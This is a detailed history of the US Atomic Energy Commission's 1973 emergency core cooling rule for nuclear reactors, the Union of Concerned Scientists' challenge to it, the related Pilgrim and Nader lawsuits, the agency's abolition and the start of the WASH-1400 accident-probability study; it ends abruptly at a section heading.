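UCS had attacked the old condition on brittleness because an operator could not tell when the cladding had become too brittle. The new rule set a numerical limit. The commissioners kept the condition on the core's shape as a basic objective, though it was still vague. *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis*, a later study from Idaho National Laboratory, describes the temperature and oxidation limits as surrogates for a coolable core. On this reading, the general condition remained to guard against unforeseen kinds of failure.

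### Why brittle cladding set the limits

The commissioners chose 2,200°F, which is more than a thousand degrees below zirconium's melting point, because of how the metal behaves after it cools. Hache and Chung (2001), in *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria*, reconstructed the reasoning from the hearing record ("LOCA" stands for loss-of-coolant accident).

When zirconium alloy gets very hot, its crystals change from a form called alpha to one called beta. Steam turns the surface into oxide, and oxygen soaks into the metal underneath. After cooling, the tube wall has a brittle outer layer of oxide, then a brittle layer of oxygen-rich alpha, and then the metal that was beta while hot. This last layer carries the load. If it is too thin or has absorbed too much oxygen, the tube can shatter when emergency water hits it, or later when something jolts it.

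Donald Hobson of Oak Ridge measured how much oxidation the cladding could stand. He heated tubes in steam, dropped them into water, cut them into short rings, and squeezed the rings until they bent or broke. When he squeezed them slowly at about 275°F, roughly the temperature of boiling water in a reflooding core, the metal lost all its ductility (its ability to bend before it breaks) once the oxide and alpha layers together made up about 44 percent of the original wall.

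The staff at first proposed the 44 percent figure as the limit. By April 1973 it had replaced this with a 17 percent limit on total oxidation, which vendors could calculate more easily. It showed that the new limit was slightly stricter. Results from other experiments fitted the 17 percent limit fairly well. When the manufacturer Combustion Engineering crushed oxidised rings, only those above 17 percent failed. In thermal-shock tests at Argonne National Laboratory, two samples broke up at about 19 and 30 percent, although another survived at 21 percent.

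Total oxidation did not explain all of Hobson's results. Six samples that had spent only two minutes at 2,400°F had more than 65 percent of their wall in the load-bearing layer, but all six broke without bending. The likely reason was that beta metal can absorb more oxygen at higher temperatures. It becomes brittle near room temperature once it contains about 0.7 percent oxygen by weight, a level it can reach at 2,400°F but not at 2,200°F. Because a limit on oxidation was not enough, the staff also proposed a temperature limit of 2,200°F.

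The manufacturers could point to tests in which oxidised cladding survived sudden cooling even though it would have counted as brittle in Hobson's ring tests. The commissioners called such results encouraging but would not base the limit on them. Rods in a core press against one another and against the grids that hold them, and nobody could calculate all those forces. The commissioners wrote that relying on the tests would assume knowledge of the accident "that we do not believe is justified", and they preferred cladding that could still bend. Hache and Chung think later tests on tightly held tubes support this caution.

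### What the lower limit does to the reaction

Worry about a runaway reaction between zirconium and steam was only a secondary reason for the 2,200°F limit. By itself, it would have led to a somewhat higher figure. But the lower limit also slows the reaction considerably. Appendix K required vendors to calculate the reaction with an equation that Baker and Just had published in 1962:

w² = 33.3 × 10⁶ × t × e^(−45,500 / RT)

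Here w is the amount of zirconium that has reacted, in milligrams per square centimetre of surface, t is the time in seconds, T is the temperature in kelvins, and R is the gas constant, 1.987 calories per mole per kelvin. The amount is squared because the oxide slows the oxygen as it thickens, so reacting twice as much metal takes four times as long.

At 2,300°F, or 1,533 kelvins, w² grows by about 10.9 every second. At 2,200°F, or 1,478 kelvins, it grows by about 6.2. The ratio is

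e^[(45,500 / 1.987) × (1/1,478 − 1/1,533)] ≈ 1.75

So for the same thickness of reacted metal, the reaction gives off heat 1.75 times as fast at the old limit as at the new one. Over the same length of time, about a third more metal reacts at the old limit (a factor of the square root of 1.75).

The equation also shows why the rule needed to deal with burst rods. Cladding 0.025 inches thick contains about 413 milligrams of zirconium per square centimetre, so it reaches the 17 percent limit when about 70 milligrams have reacted. If the rod has burst, steam reacts with both sides of the cladding, so each side has to react only half as much and, at a constant temperature, the cladding reaches the limit in a quarter of the time. If the rod first swells to a third more than its normal width, the wall also becomes a quarter thinner.

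| State of the rod | Time to 17 percent at 2,300°F | Time to 17 percent at 2,200°F |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 7.6 minutes | 13.2 minutes |
| Burst, without swelling | 1.9 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| Burst after swelling by a third | 1.1 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

In a real accident the temperature rises and falls, so these times are only a guide, but swelling and bursting affect them much more than the hundred-degree difference does. An intact rod at the new limit has thirteen minutes, while a badly swollen, burst one has less than two. A code that left out this damage could therefore show a core well within the limits even though its weakest rods exceeded them.

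The results Oak Ridge reported in early 1971 also make more sense in these terms. Cladding had become significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F and after thirty-five minutes at 1,950°F. By the Baker-Just equation, about 60 milligrams of metal per square centimetre would have reacted in the first case and 51 in the second. The times differed more than seventeenfold but the amounts of reacted metal were similar, so oxidation was a much better guide to brittleness than temperature alone.

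Hache and Chung stress that the 17 percent limit depends on this equation. A more accurate equation would predict less oxidation for the same accident, so the limit would have to be lower to give the same protection. An engineer who switched to the better equation but kept the 17 percent limit could get a less cautious result.

### What Appendix K made the codes assume

For the rest of the accident, Appendix K similarly required vendors to calculate some things in detail and assume the worst about others.

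The calculation started with the state of the reactor before the pipe broke. Vendors had to assume that the reactor had been running continuously at 102 percent of its licensed power, with its hottest spots as hot as the licence allowed. They also had to allow for fuel densification, in which the pellets shrink during use and leave a wider gap inside the cladding. Heat crosses the wider gap less easily, so the pellets run hotter and hold more heat when the pipe breaks. Vendors had to set the decay heat after shutdown 20 percent above the values in a proposed American Nuclear Society standard.

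For blowdown, the code had to cover a range of breaks, up to the largest pipe breaking completely in two. Boiling water cools a fuel rod very well until steam blankets the surface. Once the code predicted a steam blanket at some point on a rod, efficient boiling could not resume there in the calculation until blowdown ended, even if the calculated conditions seemed to allow it. The code also had to exclude emergency water that steam would sweep out of the break.

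For the refill and reflood stages, vendors had to assume the most damaging failure of a single piece of emergency equipment. If water rose through the core at less than an inch a second, too slowly to cover twelve-foot rods in 144 seconds, vendors could count only cooling by steam. The code also had to allow for swollen or burst rods partly blocking the flow channels.

Vendors also had to justify their heat-transfer formulas. Milton Shaw had been unable to tell Ford whether the Groeneveld formula came from experiments under steady or changing conditions. Appendix K still allowed the formula, with some restrictions, but required vendors to compare such formulas with applicable data from both kinds of experiment and show that, on average, they predicted no more cooling than occurred in the experiments. The AEC declared the existing formulas from FLECHT, the main series of reflooding experiments,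 "not acceptable" and told vendors to show that any replacement was conservative.

Some changes could make the calculation less severe. The AEC wrote that many of them replaced "broad conservative assumptions" with more detailed calculations. For example, vendors could now try to prove that emergency water began to stay in the vessel before blowdown ended. The interim criteria had treated all the water injected before that point as lost. The new approach may be more realistic, but it makes the results depend more on the codes.

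The commissioners argued that the requirements together left an adequate margin. They thought that the blowdown calculation probably overstated the heat left in the fuel by the equivalent of several hundred degrees, and that assuming the reactor had been running forever before the accident added 5 to 15 percent to the decay heat. They wrote that the core "would suffer very little damage" if the limits held.

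This argument is stronger than the one the AEC made in 1971, because the opinion and the rule set out the assumptions one by one. But the commissioners could not measure the largest margin. They acknowledged that nobody yet had an accepted way to calculate heat transfer during blowdown more accurately, and they called the margin from the Baker-Just equation "uncertain". Outsiders could now see what the AEC was relying on, but they still had to trust its judgment about how much margin the cautious assumptions provided.

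### How much power the plants gave up

When the staff proposed the stricter criteria in late 1972, it thought some reactors might have to run as much as 20 percent below full power until their owners improved the emergency cooling. Others doubted that any plant would have to reduce power. The AEC warned that compliance with the final rule "may require that restrictions be imposed on reactor operation".

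Some reactors had to accept lower initial power ratings even before the rule came out. In its September 1973 letter, the ACRS explained that the staff's assumptions about fuel densification, combined with the interim criteria, had tightened the limits on how much heat any part of the core could produce. Operators also had to monitor their cores more closely. The committee thought these measures prudent for reactors that were larger and more intensely powered than earlier ones.

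It is hard to say how much further the final rule itself reduced output. The densification limits and the new criteria both restricted the heat from the hottest fuel, and the AEC included densification in the new calculation. Operators could also partly comply by spreading power more evenly across the core, which lowers the hottest spot without lowering total output. The 20 percent forecast was speculation about the worst-affected plants, not a record of what happened.

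The timetable delayed the rule's effect. The staff had wanted operating plants to submit new calculations within four months of publication. The commissioners gave the plants six months, starting thirty days after publication, so the first deadline fell in early August 1974. The commissioners also allowed extensions and exemptions for good cause. Once a plant submitted its calculations, it had to stay within both the old limits and the new ones it had proposed. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards did not finish reviewing the manufacturers' new methods until November, according to its *Report on Evaluation Models for Commission Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1974).

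UCS could not get a court to settle the question for Pilgrim, the plant where its challenge had begun. The AEC's environmental review had assumed that Pilgrim would run at full power. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Comm'n*, a federal court accepted that assumption in June 1974 because it considered it too speculative to weigh the costs of partial power under criteria the AEC had not yet settled.

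### Were the changes cosmetic?

In late 1972, a year before the final rule, Kendall called the changes in the staff's proposal largely "cosmetic". The commissioners adopted most of that proposal, so his criticism also applies to the final rule.

The staff came close to agreeing with him about the limits. In its concluding statement, it described the switch from a temperature limit alone to limits on both temperature and oxidation as the only significant change in the criteria themselves, and pointed out that the AEC had foreseen it in 1971. The limits on hydrogen and long-term cooling hardly changed.

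The rule as a whole was still more than "cosmetic", because it corrected errors that could make a dangerous core look safe. UCS's best argument in October 1971 had been that the AEC calculated cooling for a core with straight rods and open channels, although Oak Ridge had seen rods swell and burst. Vendors now had to predict that damage without underestimating it, and meet the limits at the damaged spot. As in the oxidation example, this could shorten the time available by a factor of seven. The new rules on heat stored in the fuel could also raise the calculated temperature.

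Kendall had a stronger criticism of what the rule left out. He thought the basic problem was a lack of knowledge, which no change in the criteria could fix. The commissioners could require a vendor to calculate how far rods would swell, but nobody had watched a full-sized core lose its water and recover. The commissioners had refused to rely on the thermal-shock tests because too little was known about conditions inside the core, and UCS had made the same objection to the codes. The commissioners answered that they had chosen pessimistic enough assumptions for the codes. That may well have been true, but they could not yet prove it with an experiment.

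Whether that was good enough depends on what one thinks a licence requires. The new rule provided no direct proof that emergency cooling would work, but it gave much better grounds than the interim criteria for believing that the calculations included enough known pessimism to cover the unknowns.

### Whose arguments changed the rule

The new treatment of swelling most clearly matches UCS's case. UCS published the argument in October 1971, the staff admitted the weakness during the hearing, and the AEC called the correction the most important change in the required calculations. The measurements came from Oak Ridge, but UCS saw what they meant for the rule and kept pressing the point until the AEC had to answer it.

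UCS had also argued that 2,300°F was too high and the condition on brittleness too vague. The AEC corrected both, but it took the new numbers from Hobson's ring tests and the staff's comparison of several sets of experiments. Philip Rittenhouse, the Oak Ridge metallurgist who had testified against the AEC's old rule and read twenty-eight names into the hearing record, also helped supply the evidence for the new rule. He had co-written the first of Hobson's reports, in January 1972. When the commissioners explained the 17 percent limit, they noted that it fell within "the Rittenhouse criteria" and found "a remarkable uniformity of opinion" about it.

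The demand for better evidence behind the heat-transfer formulas is consistent with Ford's questions to Shaw, though staff experts had been uneasy about some of the experiments since 1971. The changes on fuel densification came more from the staff, which had been developing its own methods for dealing with it. Manufacturers did not get the looser limits they requested, and General Electric did not get to keep the old ones, but vendors gained some freedom to replace cautious assumptions with detailed calculations.

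The AEC might have made many of these changes even without UCS. It had called the 1971 criteria interim, Oak Ridge was still producing results, and the ACRS wanted improvements. But in June 1971 the AEC had received Rosen and Colmar's objections and gone ahead anyway. The hearing put those objections on the public record, let the laboratory scientists answer questions about them, and required the staff to respond in writing. The challenge therefore probably led to a stricter and better-explained rule, or at least brought it sooner.

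UCS did not get what it wanted most, because the commissioners refused to treat the lack of full-scale tests as a reason to stop licensing. The rule also did not require the improved cooling systems that the ACRS wanted in new plants. Until 28 December 1974, the AEC could still issue construction permits under the interim criteria if the finished plants met the final criteria before operating, so a utility could again start building before it had shown that its emergency cooling met the standard.

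## Licences, lawsuits and the end of the Atomic Energy Commission, 1972 to 1975

The AEC kept licensing reactors throughout the national hearing. In autumn 1972, while witnesses were still testifying, it told its local licensing boards to disregard emergency cooling and proceed with seventeen new plants. It argued that the country badly needed the plants and that they were safe enough. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, the Consolidated National Intervenors felt betrayed. They had worked within the AEC's procedures for a year and a half, and the AEC was now committing itself to existing designs before it had ruled on them.

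### Licensing without the cooling question

The instruction was less sudden than this account suggests. The Pilgrim board had already dropped UCS's objections to the cooling criteria in December 1971. On 8 January 1972, the AEC announced that the upcoming national hearing would "not affect the orderly resolution" of emergency cooling in pending licence cases. The notice referred to "existing regulations", under which a plant only had to meet the interim criteria. McGowan reads it as an instruction to finish the pending cases on that basis, though an intervenor could have taken it to mean that local boards would still examine emergency cooling. Boston Edison got its operating licence for Pilgrim on 15 September 1972, almost three months before the safety testimony in the national hearing ended.

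The AEC had practical reasons for holding a single hearing. Walker and Wellock report that the regulatory staff's caseload grew by about 600 percent between 1965 and 1970, while the staff grew by only about 50 percent. The average construction permit review went from about a year to more than eighteen months. Intervenors were also raising the same objections in case after case, often without the witnesses needed to settle them. A single hearing avoided that and helped citizens' groups that could not afford to fight at dozens of plants. McGowan notes that both environmentalists and the industry had asked for one.

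Henry Kendall concluded that the AEC had known the hearing's outcome all along. He thought the agency had used the hearing mainly to keep a troublesome safety question out of local cases while nuclear power was coming into large-scale use. Walker and Wellock partly agree. They say the AEC hoped the hearing would help resolve the technical issues, but also wanted to keep emergency cooling from becoming a major obstacle to licensing.

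Kendall was wrong about the rule itself, since the final criteria were stricter than the interim ones, which the manufacturers had opposed. But he was right that the AEC never treated licensing as an open question. It could have held back new operating licences until it ruled, or limited new plants to partial power, but it did neither, so delay hurt only the intervenors. By 1972 American utilities had 127 million kilowatts of reactor capacity running, under construction or on order, equal to about 40 percent of the country's total generating capacity in 1970. Primack and von Hippel expected that by about 1976 so many reactors would be running that even a major catastrophe might not shut them down.

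### The Pilgrim case

UCS appealed within the AEC against Pilgrim's licence, lost in December 1972, and went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. UCS argued that the AEC should have waited for the outcome of the national hearing, or licensed Pilgrim only at a power so low that a loss of coolant would not be dangerous. In 1974 the court rejected all ten of UCS's complaints in an opinion by Judge McGowan.

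UCS said that the AEC had denied it a hearing on emergency cooling before the plant started up. McGowan answered that an agency may act before a full hearing when the public interest in acting promptly is strong enough, and that UCS had received its hearing in Bethesda. If every challenge to the criteria stopped a licence, he wrote, intervenors could "impose a moratorium on licensing" against the AEC's judgment. He rejected limiting the plant to partial power for the same reason. He also wrote, inaccurately, that only UCS saw a possibility of harm. Robert Colmar of the AEC's own staff had told the national hearing that he wanted reactor power reduced until there was better evidence.

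Much of the case depended on which objections a local board could hear, which McGowan explained with a hypothetical rule. Suppose the AEC has decided that cladding is safe up to 2,300°F and that any reactor of a certain design will keep it below that temperature. An intervenor who says that a plant's cladding will turn brittle might mean that the plant doesn't follow the design, that the design won't keep the cladding below 2,300°F, or that 2,300°F is too hot. A local board could consider only whether the plant followed the design, because the other objections disputed the AEC's rule. UCS's case against emergency cooling was almost entirely a challenge to the AEC's actual rule, and UCS offered no evidence specific to Pilgrim on its main cooling objections.

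The criteria also limited what UCS could ask about other hazards. The one issue left for the board was whether Pilgrim could keep hydrogen below an explosive concentration after a loss of coolant. UCS wanted to ask about the larger amount of hydrogen that would form if emergency cooling failed. The board allowed questions only about the amount expected if the cooling worked, and McGowan agreed. The regulatory staff assumed a large release of radioactivity from the fuel when it judged the site's suitability, but a local hearing could not consider what would happen at Pilgrim if the cooling criteria were wrong.

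UCS also accused the AEC of ignoring evidence against the criteria, citing the Oak Ridge letter of December 1971 and a February 1971 memo from the director of reactor development, the post Milton Shaw held. The memo stated that "no assurance is yet available" that emergency water would arrive in time to keep the fuel from melting. Fourteen months after the memo, Shaw testified that no important data were missing.

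McGowan was not persuaded. He thought the Oak Ridge letter showed only that experts disagreed. The memo was older than the criteria, and the AEC had acknowledged gaps in its knowledge when it announced them and said it would make cautious assumptions to allow for those gaps. He wrote that if the court blocked a licence because of disagreement and a lack of direct tests, it would be replacing the AEC's judgment with that of UCS.

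But he wrote that if UCS had shown that the AEC had substantial evidence against the criteria, the court would have had to "consider deeply" whether the AEC had abused its discretion. In a June 1971 memo, Morris Rosen and Colmar had warned the AEC's task force not to base licensing on the computer codes. Their memo would have been a better exhibit than either of those he discussed. It might not have changed the result, because the AEC could have replied that it had considered their view and preferred Stephen Hanauer's.

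The AEC made one small concession to UCS, telling the court that it would offer a hearing on any changes to Pilgrim's licence needed to meet the new standards. McGowan added that a significant cut in power would require reassessing the plant's environmental costs and benefits. Any cut was likely to be small. In May 1973 the AEC's director of regulation had estimated that the stricter criteria would reduce power by 5 percent on average, and by somewhat less at boiling-water reactors such as Pilgrim.

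### Ralph Nader and the press

By the autumn of 1972 Kendall and Daniel Ford no longer expected much from the AEC's procedures. They decided to take the hearing record to the public and pressure the AEC and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Robert Gillette had just published a series of long articles on reactor safety in *Science*, and the *New York Times* and other leading papers began to cover the subject regularly. Kendall and Ford also testified before California's legislature and its Public Utilities Commission.

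Their most famous ally was Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate known for attacking the car industry's safety record. Nader became interested in reactors in late 1971 but did not want to join the intervenors until he had studied the issue. In January 1973, after reading the record and hearing from Kendall and Ford, he joined forces with them. He then repeated UCS's arguments in speeches, at press conferences and on television.

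On 31 May 1973 ABC broadcast an hour-long documentary on reactor safety that included interviews with Ford, Kendall, Shaw and several AEC commissioners. The same day, Nader and the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued the AEC to shut down twenty nuclear plants.

### The attempt to close twenty plants

Nader alleged in his complaint that a serious accident could kill and injure hundreds of thousands of people, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Injunction Sought Against Operation of Twenty Nuclear Power Plants* (1973). He argued that the AEC had broken its legal duty by licensing the plants under the interim criteria, and asked a federal trial court to stop them from operating. Myron Cherry, the intervenors' lawyer, also represented Nader, and Kendall supplied the technical affidavits. Nineteen utilities and General Electric joined the case on the AEC's side.

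The complaint claimed that the AEC's scientific advisers were "virtually unanimous" that the criteria did not ensure effective cooling. This claim went well beyond the evidence. Philip Rittenhouse had named twenty-eight colleagues with reservations, but experts who thought the criteria were adequate had also testified at the hearing. The AEC's side filed affidavits saying that Kendall had misrepresented some of the people he quoted.

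Judge John Pratt heard the arguments on 28 June, wrote his ruling over the lunch break and dismissed the case that afternoon. In the version printed in the Environmental Law Reporter as *Nader v. Ray* (1973), he said that the court had no power to substitute its judgment for the AEC's. He also held that the law required Nader to put his case to the AEC first and then challenge its decision in the appeals court.

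Pratt's fuller findings in *Nader v. Ray* (1973), in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, list the chances to object that Nader and Friends of the Earth had missed. They had not commented on the interim criteria in 1971 or contested the safety of any of the twenty plants in its licensing case. Nor had they taken part in the national hearing, though the hearing board had admitted a new member to the intervenors' coalition as late as June 1972. That coalition, which had done all the work in Bethesda, was not a plaintiff. Nader was sensibly cautious about joining before he understood the subject, but this badly weakened him in court.

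Pratt also weighed the harm on each side. He found that closing the plants could cause significant power shortages in areas including Chicago, New York, New England and Florida, and would make utilities burn more oil from "unstable foreign sources". He called the harm to Nader from leaving them open "purely speculative", because it depended on a series of very unlikely events. Nader's side had not contradicted the affidavits on this point, but nobody had tested the claim at the national hearing either.

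Nader then made the same request to the AEC, to shut the plants or reduce their power. The AEC refused. It said that no one could guarantee complete safety, that the interim criteria gave "reasonable assurance", and that none of the experts Nader relied on supported his request. The last point was fair with regard to a shutdown, but Colmar had wanted a cut in power.

The appeals court upheld the refusal on 30 May 1975, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. NRC* (1975). By then the AEC no longer existed and the final criteria had replaced the interim ones. Nader's lawyers had pointed out that the AEC's own General Design Criterion 35 required "abundant" emergency cooling. They argued that the interim criteria did not guarantee this, so meeting them did not show that a plant met Criterion 35. In the D.C. Circuit's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), Judge Spottswood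 Robinson answered that the AEC had written the interim criteria to define "abundant", so a plant that satisfied them also satisfied Criterion 35.

Robinson also worried that if critical testimony at a safety hearing could close reactors, an agency could hardly consider a stricter rule without risking the closure of plants it had already licensed. This is a real problem, because it would give a regulator a reason never to ask whether its rules were good enough. But his account of the evidence was too generous to the AEC. He wrote that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had given the interim criteria "unqualified support", although the committee had warned in January 1972 that some provisions might not be conservative.

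### Why the judges deferred

The Atomic Energy Act required the AEC to make sure that reactors would "provide adequate protection" to the public. The AEC took this to mean "reasonable assurance" of safety, and in 1961 the Supreme Court accepted that reading. Congress had given the AEC the job of deciding how much assurance was reasonable. In Nader's appeal, the judges asked only whether the AEC's decision was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful, so a judge could think the AEC was probably mistaken and still have to uphold its decision.

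This made UCS's best evidence, the disagreement among the AEC's experts, much less useful in court. It had embarrassed the AEC at the hearing, because the agency had claimed its criteria were sound, but in court it suggested that qualified people could reasonably take either side, which was a reason to leave the choice to the agency. McGowan observed that scientists are rarely unanimous. He added that cases like this went "far beyond the normal ken of judges", and that the parties would largely have to win or lose them at the agency.

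Courts have good reason for this restraint, because a judge has no sensible way to choose between two heat-transfer formulas. But it works only if the agency has weighed the evidence honestly, and the editing of the Idaho reports gave some reason to doubt that it had.

Courts deferred much less to the AEC when a statute set the procedure it had to follow. In the 1971 Calvert Cliffs case, the D.C. Circuit struck down an AEC rule that barred licensing boards from independently weighing a plant's environmental costs and benefits unless someone raised the issue. The judges held that the rule broke the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which required agencies to consider the environment "to the fullest extent possible". Later that year, in *Izaak Walton League of America v. Schlesinger*, a federal district judge in Washington, D.C. blocked an interim operating licence because he thought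 the AEC had probably violated a clear legal duty.

Pratt distinguished Nader's suit from that case. A court can tell whether an agency has prepared a review the law requires without deciding whether the review is right. UCS and Nader were asking judges to find that a safety judgment was wrong, and they could point to no comparable duty in the Atomic Energy Act.

### Shaw loses safety research

UCS's allies had more success in changing who ran the AEC's safety research. In May 1972, a month after Shaw testified poorly, Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee proposed taking safety research away from Shaw's division. Oak Ridge was in Baker's state, and its director, Alvin Weinberg, was an old friend of his. Baker admitted consulting people at the laboratory but denied that the idea was Weinberg's. James Schlesinger, the AEC's chairman, and senior members of the Joint Committee defended Shaw, and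 the proposal failed.

In January 1973 President Nixon moved Schlesinger to the Central Intelligence Agency. Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist from Seattle, replaced him at the commission. Few people in Washington took her seriously at first. In mid-May she pushed through a reorganisation much like Baker's, with the help of new members of the Joint Committee. Shaw kept the breeder reactor but lost all safety research on conventional reactors. The trade press reported that he was "absolutely furious" and that safety researchers in Idaho were "dancing in the streets". A few weeks later Shaw resigned at Ray's demand.

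She chose Herbert Kouts, a former chairman of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, to run the research. When a reporter asked whether she expected real changes under him, she replied, "Good heavens, I would hope so."

The hearing probably helped bring about the reorganisation. Sworn testimony there had put the censorship of the Idaho reports on the record, and Shaw's testimony had made him harder to defend. Primack and von Hippel give credit partly to the intervenors and partly to the change of leadership. The change of leadership looks essential, because the same idea had failed a year earlier under Schlesinger, when most of the damaging testimony was already public. Nader's lawsuit and the ABC documentary followed the reorganisation by about two weeks, so neither could have prompted it directly.

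Researchers now had a director whose main job was the safety of the reactors that utilities were building. But Kouts still worked for the AEC, which continued to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Primack and von Hippel complained that Ray's reform did not address this central problem.

### Why Congress abolished the AEC

Congress abolished the AEC through the Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974. In January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety regulation, and another new agency, the Energy Research and Development Administration, took over the laboratories, weapons work and reactor development.

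UCS's main political complaint, that one agency should not both promote and regulate nuclear power, was much older than UCS, so the group cannot take all the credit for this change. By 1960 both the AEC and the Joint Committee were studying the problems of combining the two jobs. The committee's staff wanted an internal licensing board whose decisions the commissioners could not overturn. The AEC wanted the commissioners to make the final decision, and in 1962 Congress sided with the AEC.

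The Calvert Cliffs ruling had also damaged the AEC before UCS published its critique of the interim criteria in October 1971. By then the AEC had been forced to rewrite its environmental rules, and reactors close to getting licences needed new reviews, which for Pilgrim meant another hearing in June 1972. Walker and Wellock think that environmental disputes, especially over the hot water that plants discharged into lakes and rivers, had weakened public support for nuclear power before emergency cooling reached the headlines. Still, the AEC could comply with the ruling by issuing new regulations, and Congress did not have to abolish it.

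The White House had its own reasons for breaking up the agency. Nixon was already seeking congressional support to reorganise the government in the spring of 1971, before UCS had published anything about reactors. At the end of June 1973 he proposed a single agency for energy research, formed largely from the AEC, and a separate commission for nuclear licensing. His main aim was to organise research on all sources of energy. That all but required separating the regulators, who would have been out of place in a research agency.

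The Arab oil embargo, which began in October 1973, made the plan to break up the AEC more urgent, and it explains the timing of the 1974 law better than anything UCS did. It also increased the pressure to license reactors quickly. In 1972, Congress had already let the AEC issue temporary operating licences before lengthy hearings had finished, to relieve power shortages. Many supporters of nuclear power could therefore favour the break-up for reasons largely unrelated to UCS's doubts about safety.

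The AEC had long relied on the Joint Committee to protect it in Congress, but other committees had begun to take an interest in the agency. In November 1971 the Senate's Interior Committee held hearings on the Calvert Cliffs decision and printed both of UCS's reports in the hearing record. The *Congressional Record* then published Rosen and Colmar's memo and parts of the letters from Oak Ridge. UCS's clearest contribution was probably to give members of Congress specific evidence that the AEC's two jobs conflicted. Members who wanted to weaken the Joint Committee for their own reasons could also use this evidence.

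Congress would probably have broken up the AEC in the mid-1970s even if UCS had never studied Pilgrim. UCS and its allies made it harder to argue that one agency should both promote and regulate nuclear power, and they may have encouraged Congress to give the new regulator more independence. Their influence is easier to see in the final cooling criteria, where the AEC had to answer specific objections, than in the law that broke up the agency, which many people wanted for different reasons.

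The NRC started with the AEC's regulatory staff, its cooling criteria and the plants it had licensed. It also inherited an unfinished study of how likely a reactor accident was, which Norman Rasmussen of MIT led.

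## The dispute over accident probabilities, 1974 to 1979

Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, first discussed the accident study with the AEC in March 1972, when he met Stephen Hanauer, whose task force had prepared the interim criteria. The national hearing on emergency cooling was then under way, but it dealt only with what would happen after a pipe broke. Rasmussen proposed to calculate how often reactors would have serious accidents of any kind, and how many people those accidents would harm. Hanauer was persuaded but uneasy, and Wellock quotes him as wondering, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

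### Why the AEC wanted a number

The AEC had already promised Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska a new version of WASH-740, its 1957 study of the worst conceivable accident, but its overworked regulatory staff had made no progress on it. The new Environmental Protection Agency was also pressing the AEC to explain why its environmental reviews left out the worst accidents. The AEC put the chance of such an accident at one in a hundred million, but had little evidence for that figure beyond its own judgment. It wanted an outsider to lead the study because its own credibility was suffering.

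Rasmussen worked on the study part-time, and Saul Levine, an AEC employee, ran it from day to day. It eventually employed nearly sixty experts and cost several million dollars.

For more than a year, the commissioners argued over whether Rasmussen should estimate deaths as well as probabilities. James Ramey, a passionate supporter of nuclear power, said, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." Dixy Lee Ray pointed out that if Rasmussen published only probabilities, anyone could combine them with the results of WASH-740. Then Myron Cherry, the intervenors' lawyer, threatened to sue for the AEC's unpublished 1965 update of WASH-740. The AEC's leaders decided they had to release it, so newspapers would get a frightening death toll whatever Rasmussen did. In May 1973 he gave the commissioners a rough estimate of one in a million for a core melt that seriously harmed the public,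 and Ramey agreed to the full study.

That September, Rasmussen told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that he expected his report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. This was an unwise prediction from the leader of a supposedly independent study, since he had done little of the detailed analysis when he gave his estimate in May.

### How the calculation worked

No large water-cooled power reactor had melted down, so Rasmussen couldn't estimate the chance of a meltdown by counting past ones. His team divided possible accidents into steps, estimated the chance of each step, and combined the results using two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken pipe, and follows what could happen next as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of a safety system and works backwards to the faults that could cause it.

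Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) explain in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that "and" and "or" gates connect the faults. An "and" gate means the system fails only if every fault happens, while an "or" gate means one fault is enough.

Suppose that a pipe breaks once in a thousand reactor-years. Emergency cooling then fails if the power supply fails, or if both of two pumps fail. The power fails one time in 1,000, and each pump fails one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently,

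P(cooling fails) ≈ 0.001 + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.0011

Suppose also that the containment building fails in one out of ten core melts. The event tree then has three outcomes:

| After the pipe breaks | Result | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling works | Core survives | Once in 1,000 reactor-years |
| Cooling fails, containment holds | Core melts, most radioactivity stays inside | Once in 1 million reactor-years |
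| Cooling and containment both fail | Large release | Once in 9 million reactor-years |

These numbers are invented, but they show how a few moderately reliable systems can produce a tiny probability. But suppose one in ten pump failures comes from a maintenance mistake that disables both pumps. The chance of losing both pumps then rises about elevenfold, and the chance of a melt nearly doubles. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Its probability is hard to estimate because someone has to think of the shared cause first.

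### One in 17,000

The AEC published a draft of the study, known as WASH-1400, in August 1974. Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor-year. That would mean one melt every 170 years on average with a hundred reactors, or every 17 years with a thousand. The estimate shocked AEC officials, who were used to thinking of a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that Rasmussen simply gave the AEC the answer it wanted, even though he had predicted a favourable result.

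The team concluded that accidents would usually do little harm to the public. It also found that most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, whereas the AEC and UCS had spent two years arguing mainly about the sudden break of a very large pipe.

The public heard more about the comparisons with everyday risks. Ramey had asked for a section that compared reactor accidents with the dangers of cars, aeroplanes and elevators, and this became the study's executive summary. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a January 1979 television episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Jim Lehrer said the study's main finding was that a serious nuclear accident was about as likely as a meteor hitting a city, or once in a million years.

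Such comparisons can be useful, but analysts can count deaths in plane crashes, whereas Rasmussen's team had to calculate deaths from reactor accidents that had never happened. The team's figures could be wrong by a large factor.

The AEC's regulatory staff also reviewed the draft. In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Muntzing told Rasmussen that the staff largely agreed the risk was very low but thought some of his calculations of the consequences were optimistic.

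### Four hundred times higher

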